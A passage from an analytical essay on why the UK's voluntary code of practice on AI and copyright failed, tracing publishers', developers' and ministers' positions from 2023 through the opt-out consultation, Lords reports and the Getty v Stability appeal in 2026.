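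The peers wanted the code to let creators exercise their rights "whether on an opt-in or opt-out basis", a weaker position than Conway's demand that permission must come first. They also wanted developers to declare when a crawler was collecting material for AI training. DMG Media, a newspaper publisher, had explained that publishers depend on search engines for revenue and often cannot tell whether a crawler serves a search engine or a training project, so they hesitate to block it.

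The Publishers Association welcomed the report, and Conway said it was "great to see" the peers backing many of the association's arguments. His statement did not mention the working group, but the peers recorded that he still supported the IPO's efforts. They based this on evidence he gave on 7 November, nearly four weeks after the last full meeting. He was pessimistic by then but had not publicly abandoned the process, and he may not have known that the full group would not meet again.

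On Monday 5 February the Financial Times reported that the group had been "unable to agree on a voluntary code of practice" and had handed responsibility back to officials, as quoted in Complete Music Update's *Planned UK code of practice on copyright and AI shelved* (2024). The government confirmed this the next morning in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. The relevant paragraphs, in the Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024), describe what each side wanted but not why they failed to agree. Ministers from the science and culture departments would now talk to both sectors and look for ways to let rightsholders find out whether developers had used their work. They promised further proposals "soon". An IPO spokesperson told Out-Law only that the discussions had "been challenging".

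That afternoon Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, told the same Lords committee that the talks had identified some "commonality" on transparency and that the government had "a pathway forward" focused on it, according to Out-Law. She did not rule out legislation. Her remarks are the closest there is to an official account of what the members agreed on, but they are very vague, since members could all favour transparency while some meant a searchable list of titles and others meant a paragraph about data sources.

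Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Commons culture committee, was "disappointed", according to the CMS Committee's *AI Regulation White Paper Consultation Government Response* (2024). Conway was milder and welcomed the government's response, according to The Bookseller, but he wanted ministers to acknowledge "the need for retrospective action and compensation" as well as future licensing and attribution. He had some reason to be calm, since the law still favoured publishers and ministers were now promising to work on one of his main demands.

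Conway was much angrier by May. Donelan had replied to the Lords report with a promise to "look closely" at copyright and AI, which Conway called "deeply disappointing". He told The Bookseller that the creative industries had engaged in good faith and still saw no "tangible commitments", and he wanted a timeline. The committee's chair, Stowell (2024), praised parts of the government's work in her letter to Donelan on 2 May but criticised its "failed series of roundtables". She wrote that its reluctance to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices", as quoted in Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse*. Donelan had cited American lawsuits as a reason for caution, but Stowell answered that ministers could commit to the principles of copyright without prejudicing anyone's case.

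### Explanations for the failure

The most common explanation is that the two sides never agreed that developers needed licences. Complete Music Update described the creative industries as adamant that they did, while many AI companies relied on data mining exceptions or on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. These public positions are well documented. The claim that they caused the talks to fail is an inference, but a strong one, because the bargain was mainly about licences. The disagreement alone does not explain why nobody found a compromise, since people who disagree about the law often reach deals anyway. OpenAI had signed one with the Associated Press while maintaining that the law did not forbid training.

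Some lawyers blamed the project itself. In City AM's *AI code of conduct ‘always doomed to fail’ say UK lawyers*, Paul Joseph of the law firm Linklaters said that "it was difficult to understand what the code was intended to achieve". The IPO had stated an aim, to make licences more available, but left the terms of the exchange open, so Joseph's criticism is partly fair. Still, members who wanted a deal could have filled the gaps themselves, so the vagueness probably made agreement harder without being the main obstacle.

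In the same article, Andana Streng of Addleshaw Goddard argued that AI companies would never volunteer for a code because tracing training data and explaining outputs would cost so much that some businesses could become "unviable". This seems inconsistent with Donelan's "commonality" unless the members had agreed on transparency only in general terms, as later evidence suggests. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for mandatory standards among the creative industries, whereas technology companies wanted high-level, industry-led commitments.

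The threat of legislation may also have discouraged compromise, though this is an inference, and no participant has publicly admitted to holding out for a law. A threat helps negotiations when both sides fear it, but the government never indicated whom a new law would favour, so each side could hope to benefit. Publishers could point to parliamentary committees that agreed with them, but they had less to gain from risking a new law because they already liked the old one. Complete Music Update also reported fears in the creative industries that ministers might propose a narrower exception. Conway did ask for a law in case the talks failed, but that does not show a desire for them to fail.

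The last explanation is that the biggest developers could train their models outside the UK. Camrose had told the House of Lords that it was "quite straightforward" for someone who intended to infringe copyright to train a model in another jurisdiction. The Intellectual Property Office's consultation paper *Copyright and AI* (2024), issued ten months after the collapse, said that leading developers did not train in the UK and so were "not obliged to respect rights under UK law". The IPO, which had chaired the talks, did not give this as the reason they failed, so that link is also an inference.

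Training abroad is a persuasive explanation, because a company has little reason to pay for licences under a law that does not apply to it. But it did not remove all the legal risk, since The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the United States in December 2023. Small British firms that could not afford to train overseas also had more reason than OpenAI to want a code. The best explanation combines training abroad with the legal disagreement. Developers thought they probably did not need licences, and UK law gave publishers little power to make them pay.

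### A hypothetical publisher and developer

An invented example shows how this could prevent a deal. Suppose a publisher owns 5,000 novels, and a developer that has bought an ebook of each wants to train one model on them. The developer's lawyers think there is a 10% chance that a court would find the training unlawful and order it to pay £5 million. The expected cost of training without a licence is therefore £500,000, and the developer will not pay more than that for permission. The publisher's lawyers put the chance of winning at 70% and value the claim at £3.5 million, so the publisher will not accept less. Legal costs would narrow the gap, but no price would suit both sides.

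The code would do little to help the developer. The developer would have to label its outputs and might have to disclose its training data, which could invite claims from other publishers. In return, it could expect to be offered a licence it does not think it needs. If it trained in a country with more permissive law and its lawyers put the risk at 2%, it would pay only £100,000 for that licence. It might pay more for something it could not otherwise get, such as unpublished manuscripts, but it could buy those without signing a code.

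Suppose a second developer offers the publisher £4 million for the exclusive right to train on the same novels. Under existing law, the publisher can accept and turn the first developer down. If the code required it to offer every signatory a licence for a "reasonable" £1 million, it could no longer promise exclusivity and might end up with £2 million from both. The code would also conflict with its best-selling author's wishes if she refused to let any AI company use her books. Even a publisher that wanted to license everything would lose bargaining power, because it could no longer hold out for a higher price by refusing.

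Under the code, a small publisher whom no developer would otherwise approach could receive £1 million instead of nothing. The two large companies could also reach a deal if they agreed about the law. If the developer accepted that the publisher had a 70% chance of winning, it would pay up to £3.5 million, seven times its earlier limit. That is one reason for publishers to insist that developers acknowledge copyright first, and for developers to refuse.

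### The opt-out proposal

The Conservative government lost office in July 2024 without producing its promised proposals. In December the new Labour government published the consultation paper, which included the sentence "This status quo cannot continue" in its ministerial foreword. The government preferred a copyright exception that would let developers mine works for AI training unless the rightsholder had opted out. A publisher that opted out could still sell licences.

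This reversed the code's starting point that a developer needed permission. The Intellectual Property Office paired the exception with measures to make developers disclose what they trained on and how they got it, and called transparency "a prerequisite". It also asked whether the government should support collective licensing. Ministers intended the measures to take effect only once rightsholders had workable technical tools for opting out. They expected legislation to be necessary eventually.

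On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, Conway called AI training without permission "the great copyright heist". He argued that technology companies should pay for content as they pay for electricity, and that the country "urgently" needed transparency regulations, according to InPublishing's *Publishers Association releases statement*. He had made essentially the same demands in 2023, when he supported a voluntary code with legislation as a fallback, but he now wanted regulation immediately.

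The government received 11,520 responses, most of which rejected its plan. Many repeated or adapted template letters, so they are a better measure of how well the creative industries had organised than of public opinion. Some AI companies and researchers also criticised the plan, but they thought it was more restrictive than the rules in other countries and doubted that it would attract AI training to the UK.

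Parliament was debating a data bill at the same time, and copyright became one of the main points of dispute. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that the resulting *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* required ministers to report on the use of copyright works in AI development within nine months of 19 June 2025. The report had to cover transparency, technical controls, licensing and enforcement, and a separate section of the act required an economic impact assessment. These duties applied to the government and did not oblige developers to disclose their data or take a licence.

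The government also brought the two sides together again in the 2025 working groups, which ministers first convened on 16 July. Vallance, by then Lord Vallance and a minister, was asked in Parliament who would decide the groups' membership and terms of reference. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government would agree the terms with stakeholders and publish them "in due course" (Vallance, 2025).

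The Publishers Association attended the July meeting with OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. On 2 December it joined Google, OpenAI and Meta at a session on what a legal duty of transparency might include. Two days later, Adam Williams of the IPO chaired a session on licensing. The UK government lists the Professional Publishers Association as attending that session, but not the Publishers Association. The government drew on these discussions for the report that the act required.

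### The decisions of 2026

The Lords committee published a second report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, on 6 March 2026 (Communications and Digital Committee, 2026). The peers no longer treated opt-in and opt-out as equally possible. They wanted the government to rule out an opt-out exception for commercial mining, make transparency mandatory for developers and help a licensing market to grow. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called this a "licensing-first" approach in *AI and copyright* (2026) and noted that developers would have to disclose more than the high-level summaries that EU law requires. The technology trade body techUK (2026) disagreed with the recommendations and wanted the government to encourage text and data mining.

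The second report also had to deal with training abroad. Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright* highlighted the question of whether a UK licensing regime can apply to a model trained in a country with looser copyright rules and then offered to British users. If it cannot, the peers' plan would be much less useful to publishers.

On 18 March the government announced that the opt-out exception was no longer its preferred plan, but it did not choose another. It would not change copyright law until it was confident the change would work for both the economy and the public. It proposed "not to intervene in the licensing market at this stage". It would work with industry on best practice for input transparency (disclosure by developers of which works they trained on), and this might inform a later law. The government gave some good reasons for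 waiting, including uncertainty about whether a looser law would bring AI investment to the UK. Its case for leaving licensing alone was weaker, because it described the market as growing to the benefit of both sides but admitted that companies disclosed too little about their deals for anyone to assess the effects fully.

In their reply to the Lords committee on 15 May, ministers wrote that AI developers "must seek permission and acquire licences" unless they could show that an exception applied, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. This was close to the statement Conway had wanted from Sunak in 2023, but ministers kept Camrose's proviso about exceptions and declined to rule out a broader exception in future. Baroness Keeley, who now chaired the committee, insisted that "only a mandatory framework" would make developers'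 practices fair, according to Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*.

Ministers had promised a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, including best practice on input transparency. They had also promised a working group on how government might help smaller creative organisations license their content. On 27 August the government replied to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data. It had not decided whether to create such a duty and was still working out what information rightsholders needed and what developers could reasonably provide.

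The review had still not appeared on 13 October, when Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask when it would. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister was responsible for the subject after a reorganisation of departments, and what the government was doing to support the "emerging" market in collective licences. Her wording suggests some progress since November 2023, when Conway knew of no such licence on sale, but it does not suggest that developers were buying them on a large scale.

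Some publishers sought a narrower law. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, worked with the News Media Association on a bill that would require automated programs visiting UK websites to identify their operator and purpose. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that in October 2026 leaders of eight national newspapers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. It would address DMG Media's complaint about crawlers and could help newspapers refuse companies that would not pay. It would help novelists much less, because a developer can download a pirated collection such as Books3 without sending a crawler to the publisher's website. Identifying today's crawlers also would not show which books a company had used in the past.

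The courts have not settled the main question either. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator during the trial, after accepting that it had no evidence the training took place in the UK. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that a company has reason to believe is an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. In December it let Getty appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy", a point the judge thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, according to Tobitt (2025).

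Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy of the work in it. If the court agrees, companies that train models abroad and supply them in the UK could face claims under UK law, and publishers would gain some of the bargaining power they lacked in 2023. The appeal will not decide whether training in the UK without a licence infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that part of its case.
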